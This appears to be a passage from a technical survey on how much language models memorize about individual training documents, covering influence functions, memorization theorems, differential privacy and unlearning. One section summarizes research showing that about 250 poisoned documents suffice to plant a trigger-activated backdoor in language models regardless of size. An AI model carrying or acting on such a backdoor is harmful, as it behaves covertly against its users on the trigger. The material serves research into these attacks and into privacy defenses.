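Influence functions can give a score near zero even to a text with no copies, because the model has learned it so well. Suppose a single weight θ affects only one token in one document, and the probability of that token is p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Training raises p from 1/1,024 to 0.999. Without the document, the weight would have stayed where it was, so the document contributed almost exactly 10 bits. At the end of training, g is −(1 − p) and the curvature H is p(1 − p)/N. The influence function therefore estimates the document's effect on its own loss as

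(1/N) × g²/H = (1 − p)/p ≈ 0.001 nats, or 0.0014 bits

This estimate is about 7,000 times too small, and it would be the same if the token had started with a probability of one in a billion. The formula uses only the slope and curvature at the end of training, which can't be used to determine how far the weight has moved. Damping would make the estimate even smaller.

Yu and colleagues identify a similar problem in real models. The usual loss for a token is −log p, and its gradient contains the factor 1 − p, so the gradient almost vanishes for tokens that the model predicts with confidence, even when they contain the fact in question. Changing the loss to −log(p/(1 − p)) removes that factor. Together with counting only the highest-scoring tokens in each document, this change raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points. The resulting scores are better for finding documents,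 but they still don't measure the number of stored bits.

Retraining avoids this error, but it also shows only effects on the behavior that researchers measure. If a network stores only the differences between two random texts, as in the capacity section's example, both texts score zero.

A high score is stronger evidence than a low one. If models trained with a document consistently encode it in 60 fewer bits than models trained without it, their weights must hold roughly that much information about it. A well-measured score in bits can therefore support an estimate of the minimum a model retains, but a low score of either kind cannot set a maximum.

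### Large effects from few bits

A document's effect on a model's other behavior is an even poorer guide to how much the model has stored about it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied how many malicious documents it takes to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears when the prompt contains a chosen trigger. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 documents were enough at every size, even though the largest models trained on over 40 times as much text as the smallest. If each document had 1,000 tokens, the 250 would make up about a millionth of the largest training set, which had 260 billion tokens.

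A backdoor requires little storage, because the model only has to link a trigger to a kind of output. Picking one trigger from a million possible phrases takes about 20 bits, and picking one of a thousand kinds of output takes about 10 more. Storing the full text of 250 documents that teach the backdoor would take about 750,000 bits, at 3 bits per token. The model can learn the behavior without retaining the wording of any of them.

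Because the 250 documents all train the model on the same link, removing one would probably change little. Each could have a leave-one-out score close to zero, even though a model trained without any of them would have no backdoor.

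## Must an accurate model retain details of individual documents?

Researchers have proved that, for some artificial tasks, any training method that comes close to the best possible accuracy must produce a model that retains much of the information in its training examples, including details that are useless for the task. The amount it must retain depends on how many examples of each kind the training data contain, and it is doubtful how far the proofs apply to language models.

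### Why rare examples matter

Neural networks that classify images and text often fit 95% to 100% of their training labels, even when they get only 50% to 80% of new examples right. To fit that closely, a network has to memorize the labels of unusual and mislabeled examples. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) tries to explain why memorizing these labels should help, which earlier theory had not done.

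Feldman's explanation is that data fall into many narrow groups, such as photographs of one bird species from one angle. A few groups are common and many are rare, a pattern known as a long tail. In a training set of n examples, many groups have only one example. If such a group makes up about 1/n of all data, memorizing the example's label helps with future examples from the same group. If the group is much rarer, memorizing the label is useless, because another example will almost never turn up. One example isn't enough to distinguish the two cases, so an algorithm has to memorize the useless labels to get the benefit of the useful ones.

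Suppose that 500 groups each make up a thousandth of the data, 500,000 others each make up a millionth, and every group has a random yes-or-no label. In a training set of 1,000 examples, about 184 of the larger groups and 500 of the smaller ones appear exactly once. Those 184 groups cover 18.4% of future data, while the 500 smaller ones cover only 0.05%. An algorithm that memorizes none of these 684 labels has to guess on the 18.4%, which raises its error by about 9 percentage points. Ignoring only the 500 labels from the smaller groups would barely affect its error, but the algorithm cannot distinguish them from the other 184 because every one of these groups appears just once.

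For examples that are the only one from their group, the theorem is

error ≥ best possible error + τ₁ × expected number of these examples that the model gets wrong

Here τ₁ is the expected share of all data that a group makes up, given that it appeared exactly once:

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

where α is a group's share and E is the average over groups. In the example above, τ₁ is about 0.27/n.

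Feldman also considers a Zipf distribution, in which the share of the i-th most common group is proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 groups and 50,000 examples, τ₁ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are the only one from their group. With ten equally common labels, the best possible error is about 15%, and an algorithm that does not fit these lone examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

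The loss of accuracy almost vanishes if no group has a share near 1/n, because nearly all the single examples then come from groups too rare to affect accuracy much. The argument also assumes that an algorithm cannot work out a group's label from the other groups.

This theorem concerns labels, which carry only a few bits each. But to use a memorized label, a model also has to recognize new members of the group, which can take far more bits.

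### Storing details that do not matter

Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, proved how much information about individual training examples an accurate model may have to retain. In one of their tasks, each example is a string of d bits from one of many clusters. Each cluster fixes the bits at a small random set of positions, and the other bits are random in each example. The model has to name the cluster that a new example comes from. If there are as many training examples as clusters, about 37% of the examples are the only one from their cluster.

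An algorithm with several examples from a cluster can find the fixed positions by looking for bits that are the same in every example. It can't do this with only one example, because the cluster's fixed bits are random zeros and ones and look exactly like the irrelevant bits.

Suppose each example has 10,000 bits and a cluster fixes 500 of them. A new example from the cluster agrees with the training example at about 5,250 positions, while an unrelated example agrees at about 5,000, give or take 50. A model that has stored the whole training example can easily detect this difference. If it has stored only 100 positions, about five of them are fixed, so the expected agreement is 52.5 instead of 50, give or take 5, and the difference is too small to be reliable. The difference grows in proportion to the number of stored positions, but the random variation grows only with the square root of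 that number. To recognize the cluster reliably, the model must therefore store a large part of the example, about 95% of which is irrelevant.

The theorem states that for every model M with close to the best possible accuracy,

I(X; M | P) ≥ c × n × d

Here X is the training set of n examples with d bits each, P is the true distribution of the data, and c is a constant that does not depend on n or d. The left side is the entropy form of unintended memorization from the first section, with P as the reference. Someone who knows P already knows every cluster's fixed positions and their values, so the formula counts only the random details of the training set.

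If the algorithm knew P, it could output the best classifier without looking at the data, and I(X; M | P) would be zero. The minimum exists because the algorithm has to learn P from too few examples. With enough data, some of these tasks need a model of only about n × log n × log d bits, ignoring constants.

Brown and colleagues designed a second task to resemble language modeling. Each cluster has its own reference string of d random bits. An example consists of the cluster's name and the beginning of its string, cut off at a random point, and the model has to predict the next bit. Since a new example can stop anywhere, the model may need any bit of the string. In the simplest version, with one training example and no errors in the string, a model whose error is within ε of the best possible must store at least

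((d + 1)/2) × (1 − h(2ε)) bits

where (d + 1)/2 is the average length of the training example and h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. For ε = 0.01, the model must store at least 86% of the average example.

In that version, the stored bits are useful because the model has to predict them. If some bits contain random errors, the model has to store the errors too, since the wrong bits cannot be identified from one example. Brown and colleagues prove that, as accuracy approaches the best possible, the model must hold nearly all the information in a large subset of its training examples.

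### How more examples lower the minimum

The proofs by Brown and colleagues rely on clusters with a single example. When a training set drawn from k clusters grows from k to about k × log k examples, almost no such clusters remain, so the proofs no longer give a useful minimum. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) extends the result to clusters with several examples.

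They study a simpler task: after training on n examples from one cluster, a model has to decide whether a new example comes from that cluster or from a background distribution. Write X for the training examples, M for the model and Z for a new example from the cluster. The model can know about Z only through X. The ordinary data processing inequality states that processing data cannot add information, so I(Z; M) ≤ I(X; M). If Z and X are only weakly related, a strong data processing inequality sets a tighter limit:

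I(Z; M) ≤ ρ × I(X; M)

where ρ is less than 1. When ρ is small, most of what the model holds about its training examples reveals nothing about new ones.

The inequality turns a requirement for accuracy into a requirement for storage. To classify with an error of at most α, the model must carry at least (1 − 2α) × log₂((1 − α)/α) bits about a new example. For an error of one third, this is a third of a bit. The model must therefore hold at least 1/(3ρ) bits about its training examples. Some of those bits describe the cluster itself, which the model has to learn anyway. A second strong inequality limits that part to a fraction τ of the total. The rest is specific to the training examples, so

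memorized bits ≥ ((1 − τ)/ρ) × (1 − 2α) × log₂((1 − α)/α)

In Gaussian clustering, each example is a list of d numbers that combine a signal from the cluster's center with random noise. If λ is the correlation between an example and the center, (1 − τ)/ρ works out to (1 − λ²)/(λ⁴n). Feldman and colleagues set λ in proportion to d^(−1/4), so that the signal is faint but a model can still learn from one example. This gives a minimum of about d/n bits.

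When d = 10,000 and λ = 0.1, corresponding numbers in two examples have a correlation of only 0.01, and ρ is 0.0001 for one training example. Comparing new examples with that training example classifies about 69% of them correctly. A model with an error of one third must hold at least 3,300 bits specific to the training example, which provide only a third of a bit about a new one. The minimum falls to 330 bits with ten training examples and to 33 with 100.

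More examples help because averaging them partly cancels the noise, so each stored number carries more signal. Feldman and colleagues describe an algorithm that averages the examples and keeps only about d/n of the numbers, which nearly matches the minimum as long as n is well below √d.

For the clusters with fixed bits that Brown and colleagues introduced, the minimum falls much faster, to about d/2²ⁿ. Each additional example rules out about half of the remaining irrelevant positions. The table shows both formulas for d = 10,000, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors:

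| Training examples from the cluster | Gaussian cluster, d/n | Cluster with fixed bits, d/2²ⁿ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 bits | 2,500 bits |
| 10 | 1,000 bits | 0.01 bits |
| 100 | 100 bits | practically 0 |

The figures show how fast each minimum falls, not how much a real model would store. The proof for clusters with fixed bits covers only values of n below a small multiple of log d, which is about 9 here. The last two entries in that column therefore extend the formula beyond its proven range.

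Each figure is a total for all the training examples in a cluster. The 100 bits for 100 examples average one bit per example, and the theorem does not determine how the bits are divided among the examples.

When the data contain many clusters, the minimum amounts a model must memorize about each one add up. Suppose 92,000 training examples of 10,000 bits each fall into 10,000 clusters, so that a typical cluster has about nine examples. Feldman and colleagues show that the d/n rule also holds, apart from logarithmic factors, for a version of the Gaussian task with bits. By that rule, the model must memorize about 1,100 bits per cluster, or 11 million in total. Feldman and colleagues describe such a total as the size of the whole dataset up to logarithmic factors, but here those factors reduce it to about 1% of the dataset's 920 million bits. In the version with bits, the need to memorize nearly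 disappears once a cluster has more than about √d × log d examples, roughly 900 here, because a majority vote at each position then recovers the cluster's center.

### Can an attacker recover the stored details?

Mutual information counts every bit that an observer with unlimited computing power could use, so these theorems do not establish that a practical attack would work. Brown and colleagues tried such an attack on artificial data. They trained simple classifiers and neural networks on the cluster task, then searched for inputs that the model assigned to a given cluster with high probability. When a cluster had only one training example, this recovered more than 97% of that example's bits on average.

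Levi and Dagan (2026) prove in *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* that training examples can be recovered in a different setting. An attacker lists possible examples, and the training set is drawn at random from that list. The attacker then applies a membership test to every entry and keeps those that pass. For 1,000 training examples and a failure probability of around 1%, the list has 100 million entries, so the test must wrongly accept no more than about one in 10 billion examples from outside the training set.

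Levi and Dagan study stochastic convex optimization, a class of learning problems in which training cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. They show that if an algorithm is accurate on every data distribution, then for some distribution an efficient attacker can recover a constant fraction of the training examples. However, the attacker designs that distribution and knows its parameters, so the result does not establish that anyone could recover examples from natural data.

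Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025), in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion for the same class of problems. They prove that for every learning algorithm there is another that does not memorize its training examples and has comparable generalization error. Their method projects the trained weights at random onto a much smaller space and rounds the result. But they define generalization error as the loss on new data minus the loss on training data. A model that ignores its training data has no such gap on average, however poor its predictions. The other theorems require accuracy, which a small gap does not guarantee. The paper's measure of memorization also differs. It counts information about which examples were in the training set, at most one bit per example, not about their contents.

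A model can also retain an example without predicting it well. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) studies a linear model that learns a shared signal from noisy examples. In the simplest case, the model is its one training example multiplied by a constant. Suppose the signal has a strength of 100 and the noise is spread over 1,000 directions. The constant that works best on new data gives a squared error of 0.09 on that data, but the model predicts 10 for the training example when the correct value is 1. A test that looks for unusually low loss on training examples would miss this example, although the model contains all of it except its scale.

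### Do the theorems apply to language models?

Feldman and colleagues argue that an accurate model must, at least in part, retain details of individual documents. A language model classifies each context by the token that comes next, and it represents similar contexts by similar lists of numbers. Natural text forms clusters in this representation, many of them rare. To predict well in a rare cluster, the model has to recognize new members from a few examples, which is the task in their theorem. They also cite an estimate by Nasr and colleagues that at least 0.852% of ChatGPT's training data can be extracted, including addresses and web links that seem to have little to do with modeling language.

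The weakest part of this argument is its assumption about signal strength. The minimum is high in these tasks because the useful information is spread thinly over thousands of features. If the correlation λ were 0.5 instead of 0.1, the same formula would require only about 4 bits for one training example and an error of one third, regardless of d. Many facts in text are closer to this case. For example, a sentence can state a museum's founding year plainly, and a model trained on millions of similar sentences can identify which words matter.

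The proofs assume that clusters are independent, so nothing an algorithm learns from one cluster reveals which details matter in another. Brown and colleagues call this assumption a significant simplification for natural language. They expect weaker results to hold without it, as long as examples mix useful and irrelevant information and the algorithm cannot separate the two. Language models can often separate them, although probably less well for unusual material.

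Current models also can't store a constant fraction of their training data. The 8-billion-parameter model in the section on capacity can store an average of about 2 bits per 1,000-token document, which contains roughly 3,000 bits. If every document were like a single example in the tasks of Brown and colleagues, storing even 1% of each would take 15 times the model's capacity. Either most text is unlike those tasks, or the model falls well short of the best possible accuracy on rare material. Both are probably true to some extent, since larger models recall more obscure facts.

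The earlier results of Morris and colleagues on deduplicated data, and of Wei and colleagues on book passages that appeared only once, also show that useful language models can retain very little about most of their documents. These results do not contradict the theorems, which apply only to models close to the best possible accuracy.

The theorems require less memorization when a cluster has more independent examples. This is compatible with the finding that models retain repeated texts best, because an exact copy is not an independent example and adds nothing that would help separate relevant details from irrelevant ones. A passage that appears 256 times word for word still counts as one example, although each appearance gives the model another opportunity to store it. Paraphrases are closer to additional examples because they share mostly the facts. This fits the earlier finding that paraphrased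 biographies can help a model recall facts from a person's name alone.

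## Can training guarantee a ceiling on what is retained about one document?

Training can guarantee such a ceiling if the developer limits how far each example can move the weights and then adds random noise. The theorems in the previous section apply only to models with close to the best possible accuracy, so a developer who accepts lower accuracy can still fix a ceiling before training begins. That ceiling holds for every example, however unusual. (The Goldfish loss makes recitation harder but does not limit what the weights hold.) Cynthia Dwork and colleagues defined the standard form of this guarantee, differential privacy, in 2006. For language models, however, the protected example is often a piece of a document, and copies of a text count as separate examples.

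### The definition and its ceiling

Differential privacy compares two training sets that differ in a single record. Training involves random choices, so each set can lead to many possible models. Training satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε (epsilon) if, for any two such sets D and D′ and any group E of possible models,

P(training on D gives a model in E) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in E)

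If ε is 0, the record has no effect. If ε is 2, changing the record can make a given result at most e², or 7.4, times as probable. Suppose someone knows that a letter in the training data names either Anna or Boris and considers both equally likely. Studying the trained model can shift the odds to at most 7.4 to 1, a probability of 88%.

A factor of e^ε corresponds to ε/ln 2 bits, or about 1.44ε, which is 2.9 bits here. No analysis of the model can exceed this limit, even with unlimited computing power and complete knowledge of the other records.

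Cuff and Yu (2016), in *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint*, proved a tighter limit on the average. For someone who knows all the other records, their result implies that the mutual information between a record and the model is at most

ε × tanh(ε/2) nats, which is never more than ε²/2 nats

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 toward 1. At ε = 0.1, the model can reveal up to 0.14 bits in the worst case but no more than 0.007 bits on average. At ε = 2, the limit on the average is 2.2 bits.

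It matters that this person already knows the other records. Cuff and Yu give the example of a database in which every record contains the same yes-or-no answer. If a program publishes the average with a little noise, anyone can work out what every record contains. The guarantee still holds, because someone who knew the other records would have known the answer anyway. Differential privacy limits what including one record adds, and counterfactual memorization measures something similar. A model trained with differential privacy can still recite a letter in full if other training documents contain the same text. The limit also covers someone who knows none of the records, but only if the records are independent.

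### A small probability of failure

Developers usually add Gaussian noise, which follows the bell curve. This noise cannot satisfy the strict definition, because a rare extreme value can favor one training set over another by any factor. Developers therefore use a relaxed version with a second parameter, δ (delta):

P(training on D gives a model in E) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in E) + δ

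Under the relaxed definition, roughly speaking, the limit of e^ε may fail with probability δ. Cuff and Yu describe a program that publishes a record in full with probability δ and otherwise publishes nothing. It satisfies this definition even with ε = 0. The average information it reveals is δ times the number of bits in the record, so this average has no upper limit if records can be arbitrarily long.

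*Lower bounds in differential privacy* (De, 2011) proves a stronger result about whole databases. Under the strict definition, the information that an output carries about a database is at most proportional to ε times the number of records. Under the relaxed definition, De constructed a program whose output reveals nearly everything about the database, however small ε is, even when δ shrinks exponentially as the database grows. The proof uses databases that differ from one another in many records, so noise that masks a change to one record is too weak to mask which database produced the output. Therefore, under the relaxed definition, ε and δ alone give no general limit on mutual information.

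The problem is small for one record of limited length. Even if the e^ε limit fails, the model can reveal no more than the whole record, so the average amount revealed cannot exceed about 1.44 × ε bits plus δ times the record's length in bits. For a 3,000-bit record and a δ of one in 10 billion, the δ term adds only 0.0000003 bits.

Limits on guessing also hold under the relaxed definition, whatever the record's length. The definition applies to every event, including a correct guess, so the relaxation can raise the chance of a correct guess by at most δ.

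### The chance of guessing a secret

Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, turned the strict definition into a limit on reconstruction. Let κ be the best chance of guessing a record without access to the model. With δ added for the relaxed definition, their bound becomes

chance of guessing it with the model ≤ κ × e^ε + δ

This is because a model trained with some fixed text in place of the record would contain no information about the record, so a guess based on that model would be right with probability at most κ. Training on the real record instead can multiply that probability by at most e^ε and add at most δ.

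Suppose the record contains a random six-digit code, which anyone has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing. At ε = 2, access to the model raises this chance to at most 7.4 in a million, plus δ.

Balle and colleagues point out that even a large ε can protect a record that is hard to guess. A passage that takes 150 bits to specify has a prior chance of 2⁻¹⁵⁰, and κ × e^ε stays below 1 until ε reaches 104. In *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023) tried to reconstruct training images from small classifiers, using every training update. Their best attack began to work well at an ε between 100 and 1,000 for handwritten digits, and between 1,000 and 10,000 for small color photographs. A better attack might succeed at a smaller ε.

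### Clipping and noise

The usual method of private training, DP-SGD, changes each step of ordinary training. The program first builds a batch by randomly including each record with a small probability q. It then calculates a separate gradient for each record and clips it, which means shrinking any gradient longer than a fixed length C to length C. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ × C to each coordinate of the sum. Finally, it updates the weights as usual.

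Clipping limits each record's effect on the sum to at most C, so the developer knows how much noise will mask that effect. If a thousand records contain the same pattern, their gradients point in similar directions and add up while the amount of noise stays the same, so the model can learn what many records share. A separate calculation combines the privacy loss from all the steps into a single ε and δ.

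Large batches help because the sum grows with the batch while the noise does not. They take a lot of computation, so developers have mostly used the method on small models or for fine-tuning. Private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data, and anything the model memorized earlier remains in its weights.

### A language model trained privately from the start

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google language model with one billion parameters, trained privately from the first step. The paper calls it the largest open-weight language model trained this way at the time. Google trained it on the 13 trillion tokens it had used for its Gemma 2 models, cut into sequences of 1,024 tokens. The privacy guarantee applies to each sequence, with ε at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

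Training took 100,000 steps, with an average of about 518,000 sequences per batch and a σ of 0.614. Noise of this size would only partly mask a sequence if an observer knew which batch contained it. Much of the protection comes from choosing the batches at random. Thirteen trillion tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences, so each sequence appears in about four of the 100,000 batches, and an observer does not know which ones.

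Sinha and colleagues also tested the model for memorization with the usual 50-token prompts from about a million training samples. It produced no exact matches and no near copies within an edit distance of 10%, whereas every Gemma model trained without a privacy guarantee produced some. A failed extraction is weak evidence by itself, but this result is what we would expect from the guarantee for text that occurs in only one sequence.

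### A sequence is not a document

VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence at a time. Data preparation packed several short documents into one sequence and split long documents across several. A document of 10,000 tokens takes up about ten sequences, and a novel of 100,000 tokens about 98. The training mixture also included some documents up to seven times, although documents from most sources appeared fewer than three times. Each copy of a sequence counts as a separate record.

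The guarantee weakens quickly when several records contain the same text. For k records together, Cuff and Yu give the general rule that ε becomes k × ε and δ becomes

δ × (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

The table applies this rule to VaultGemma's parameters. It shows the guarantee's upper limit on the chance of guessing a text, assuming each copy of the text fits inside one sequence.

| Copies | ε for all copies together | Random six-digit code | Passage of 150 bits |
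|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 in a million | 1 in 9 billion |
| 3 | 6 | 0.04% | 1 in 140 million |
| 5 | 10 | 2.2% | 1 in 2.6 million |
| 7 | 14 | no limit | 1 in 48,000 |
| 13 | 26 | no limit | no limit |

With seven copies, the bound for the six-digit code exceeds 100%, so it sets no limit. The longer passage is still protected, because it is so hard to guess that almost all of its bound comes from δ. With 13 copies, δ exceeds 1 and the guarantee no longer limits anything.

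The same rule does not limit what the model retains about a whole novel, even one that appears only once in the training data, because the novel's text fills far more than 13 sequences. The rule still protects each passage that occurs in only one sequence. Famous passages usually lack this protection because quotations and copies elsewhere on the web put them in more sequences.

A developer could instead treat a whole document, or everything by one author, as a single record. The program would then clip the combined gradient of that text, and for the same ε the model would learn less from long documents. The guarantee would still not cover copies of the text in other people's documents.

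### Counting bits from the noise schedule

The general rule for copies is pessimistic because it uses only the final ε and δ. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (Bourne and Allison, 2026) calculates a limit in bits directly from the sampling rate q, the noise level σ and the number of steps. This limit holds for an observer who sees the weights after every step and knows all the other records, so it also covers anyone who sees only the finished model.

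At each step, this observer can subtract the contributions of the other records from the update. What remains is noise, plus the target record's clipped gradient if the record was in the batch. In the worst case, this comes down to a single number that follows one of two distributions. Without the record, the number follows N(0, σ²), a bell curve centered on 0 with standard deviation σ. If training included the record, there is a probability q that the curve is centered on 1 instead. (Lengths are in units of C.) The information revealed at one step is at most

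D[(1 − q) × N(0, σ²) + q × N(1, σ²) ‖ N(0, σ²)] nats

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two distributions give to an observation. Adding up the steps and dividing by ln 2 gives a total in bits. The size of the network does not enter the calculation.

Bourne and Allison applied this to image classifiers and measured the classifiers' accuracy on two datasets. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten categories. CelebA contains celebrity portraits, and the task was to predict whether the person was labeled male.

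| ε | Limit on the average bits revealed about one image | 1.44 × ε | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.4 | 18.7% | 92.3% |
| 2 | 0.17 | 2.9 | 37.3% | 94.6% |
| 8 | 1.8 | 11.5 | 65.5% | 95.7% |
| 64 | 33 | 92 | 76.5% | 96.3% |
| No noise | no limit | no limit | 90.5% | 97.1% |

A limit in bits also implies a minimum average error for any reconstruction. On CelebA at ε = 16, where the limit is 5.1 bits, the average error of any attack must be at least 51% of the error from guessing without the model. The attacks tested had much higher average error than this minimum. Some individual images had errors below it, which is possible because the bound applies to the average over images.

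Neither paper applies the formula to VaultGemma, but the published settings are enough for an estimate. When q is very small, the total for T steps is approximately

T × q² × (e^(1/σ²) − 1)/(2 × ln 2) bits

With 12.7 billion sequences and a batch of 518,000, q is about 0.000041. For 100,000 steps and a σ of 0.614, the formula gives about 0.0016 bits per sequence, compared with roughly 3,000 bits in the sequence's text. The estimate assumes that all 13 trillion tokens were in the training set and that the program chose each sequence independently. VaultGemma closely approximated that sampling.

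This ceiling applies to every sequence, because the calculation assumes the largest gradient that clipping permits. But it limits only an average over the random choices in training and over what the sequence might have contained, so an unlucky training run could reveal more. If the sequences are independent, the ceilings add up to about 20 million bits for the whole training set. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a network of VaultGemma's size could store 3.6 billion bits, so the noise limits retention far more tightly than the network's capacity does.

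VaultGemma and the CIFAR-10 classifier in the second row of the table both have an ε of 2, yet their limits in bits differ by a factor of about 100. The value of ε depends on rare outcomes, and VaultGemma's δ is tens of thousands of times smaller, so its ε accounts for far rarer outcomes. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle likewise found that how well an attacker can reconstruct the data can differ considerably between training settings with the same ε and δ. A published ε is therefore a poor measure of how many bits a model retains, unless the training settings are published too.

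One can extend the estimate to copies, although Bourne and Allison leave groups of records to future work. With k copies, the chance that a batch contains one is about k × q, and the ceiling depends on the square of that chance, so seven copies would raise it 49-fold, to about 0.08 bits. If the copies contained a six-digit code, which takes 20 bits to specify, an average of 0.08 bits would allow the network to reveal the code in fewer than 1% of training runs. The general rule for seven copies gives no limit. For a novel that appears once and fills 98 sequences, the ceiling would be about 15 bits, out of some 300,000 bits in its text.

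These figures also depend on the training program working as described. Auditors can test that separately.

### The cost in accuracy and knowledge

The noise makes a model less accurate, and the loss is greater when more of the task relies on rare information. In the table of image classifiers, an ε of 2 lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points on CelebA, where the model learns one distinction from tens of thousands of portraits, and by 53 points on CIFAR-10. Bourne and Allison did not adjust the training settings for each ε, so better tuning could reduce these losses.

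Sinha and colleagues compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and with the largest GPT-2 model, from 2019. They concluded that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues tested the same three models on factual writing. They gave each model the title of a Wikipedia article, had it write the article, and used another language model to split the text into separate claims and check them against the original. The table combines results from both papers.

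| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing the right continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Correct claims in articles about AI | 43.2% | 51.9% | 27.7% |
| Correct claims in articles about science | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |
| Correct claims in random Wikipedia articles | 22.0% | 26.6% | 17.6% |

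Privacy explains only part of the gap, because Gemma 3 also benefited from a newer training method. Ramesh and colleagues therefore included Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same data mixture as VaultGemma but has twice as many parameters. It scored 49.4%, 50.3% and 28.7% on the three writing tests, also well above VaultGemma.

The most striking result is for science, where the two models made correct claims at about the same rate, even though the science articles all date from after GPT-2's training and were probably in VaultGemma's training data.

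The relative loss is greatest on trivia, where VaultGemma's score is less than a third of Gemma 3's. This is consistent with the estimate in bits. If the ceiling rises with the square of the number of sequences that contain a fact, a 20-bit fact would have to appear in more than 100 sequences before VaultGemma could store all of it. The actual number may be much higher, because the ceiling is only an upper limit on what the model can learn. The noise restricts learning of obscure historical dates in the same way as private phone numbers.

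Ramesh and colleagues had expected private models to know fewer rare facts. They were more concerned that the models made false claims instead of leaving those facts out. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. These included 124 articles about AI, mostly on products that did not exist when GPT-J was trained. When the model wrote about those topics, 37.7% of its claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8, compared with 32.9% for the original model. Fine-tuning at ε = 8 therefore taught the model almost nothing measurable about these topics, and it probably made false claims because, like the original model, it did not know the facts. Knowledge from the original training was largely unaffected.

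They also found that private training spreads a model's probability over more possible next tokens. In a small artificial model of invented facts, adding noise moved probability from true statements to false ones. This shift may contribute to larger models' errors, but the experiments do not separate its effect from the effect of knowing fewer facts.

Ramesh and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on 30 invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, and varied how often each one appeared. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes over the data. At ε = 30, it needed 60 appearances per pass, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none of the facts, even with 900 appearances in total. These thresholds do not apply to large training runs, because a dataset this small requires a lot of noise relative to the gradients. VaultGemma learned many facts at ε =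 2 because its batches contained half a million sequences. But more data would not help a model learn a fact that appears in only one record, because the guarantee limits what the model can learn from that record.

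## Can these limits verify that hazardous knowledge has been removed?

None of the limits in the earlier sections can verify that hazardous knowledge has been removed. Knowledge of a dangerous subject, such as biological weapons, comes from thousands of documents and takes up very few bits, so a model can have it while retaining almost nothing about any one document. Testers have to look for the knowledge itself, and the most informative test is to retrain the model on some of the removed facts and check whether others return. If they do, the weights still held them, but the weights may hold them even if none return.

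### Removing documents and removing knowledge

Researchers use the word "unlearning" both for removing particular documents from a model, such as a person's letters, and for removing everything a model has learned about a dangerous subject. Triantafillou and colleagues propose calling the removal of particular documents "untraining" and keeping "unlearning" for the removal of a subject.

They define untraining and unlearning by comparison with training a new model from scratch. Untraining should give the model that would result from training without the listed documents, and unlearning should give the one that would result from training without any document on the subject, listed or not. Because training is random, the comparison is between distributions of models. Removal is exact if it produces every possible model with the same probability as retraining does. Under a looser definition,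 which uses the limits of differential privacy, the two probabilities can differ by at most a factor of e^ε, plus δ.

Retraining from scratch without the deleted data is guaranteed to remove its influence, but it takes too much computation to repeat for every request. Splitting the data into parts and training a separate network on each reduces the work, because a deletion then requires retraining only one network.

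Suppose 1,000 training documents explain a procedure and a developer lists ten of them for removal. A model retrained without the ten learns the procedure from the other 990, so perfect untraining leaves the knowledge in place. If the original model had memorized nothing specific to the ten, perfect untraining would hardly change it. Unlearning has to remove what the model learned from all 1,000 documents, using only the ten as examples. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments by Goel and colleagues on corrupted training data, in which methods built for untraining failed badly when only some of the corrupted examples were listed.

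The goal also determines which tests make sense. A membership test may find no sign that the ten documents were in the training data, even though the model can still explain the procedure.

### What the weights cannot prove

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed that a company cannot prove it has removed a document by presenting the new weights, because training on different data can produce the same weights. Suppose a model's only weight is the mean of its training data. Training on 4, 5 and 6 gives a weight of 5, and so does training on 4 and 6 alone. If someone asks the company to delete the 5, it can do nothing and correctly say that retraining without the 5 would give the same model.

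Something similar is possible with neural networks, because each training step uses the average gradient of a small batch of examples, and a different batch can have almost the same average. Thudi and colleagues drew batches at random, kept the best match, and found close substitutes for standard models and datasets. A dishonest developer could use such substitutes to write a training log that omits the deleted document. An auditor who repeated the logged steps would get the recorded weights, apart from small differences like those a change of hardware causes.

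Thudi and colleagues conclude that an auditor can check only the procedure. The developer has to use a method known to remove a document's effect and let outsiders confirm that it ran. This matters most for untraining, where a person wants to know what happened to their data. For hazardous knowledge, the concern is whether someone can get it out of the weights, and a forged log does not affect that.

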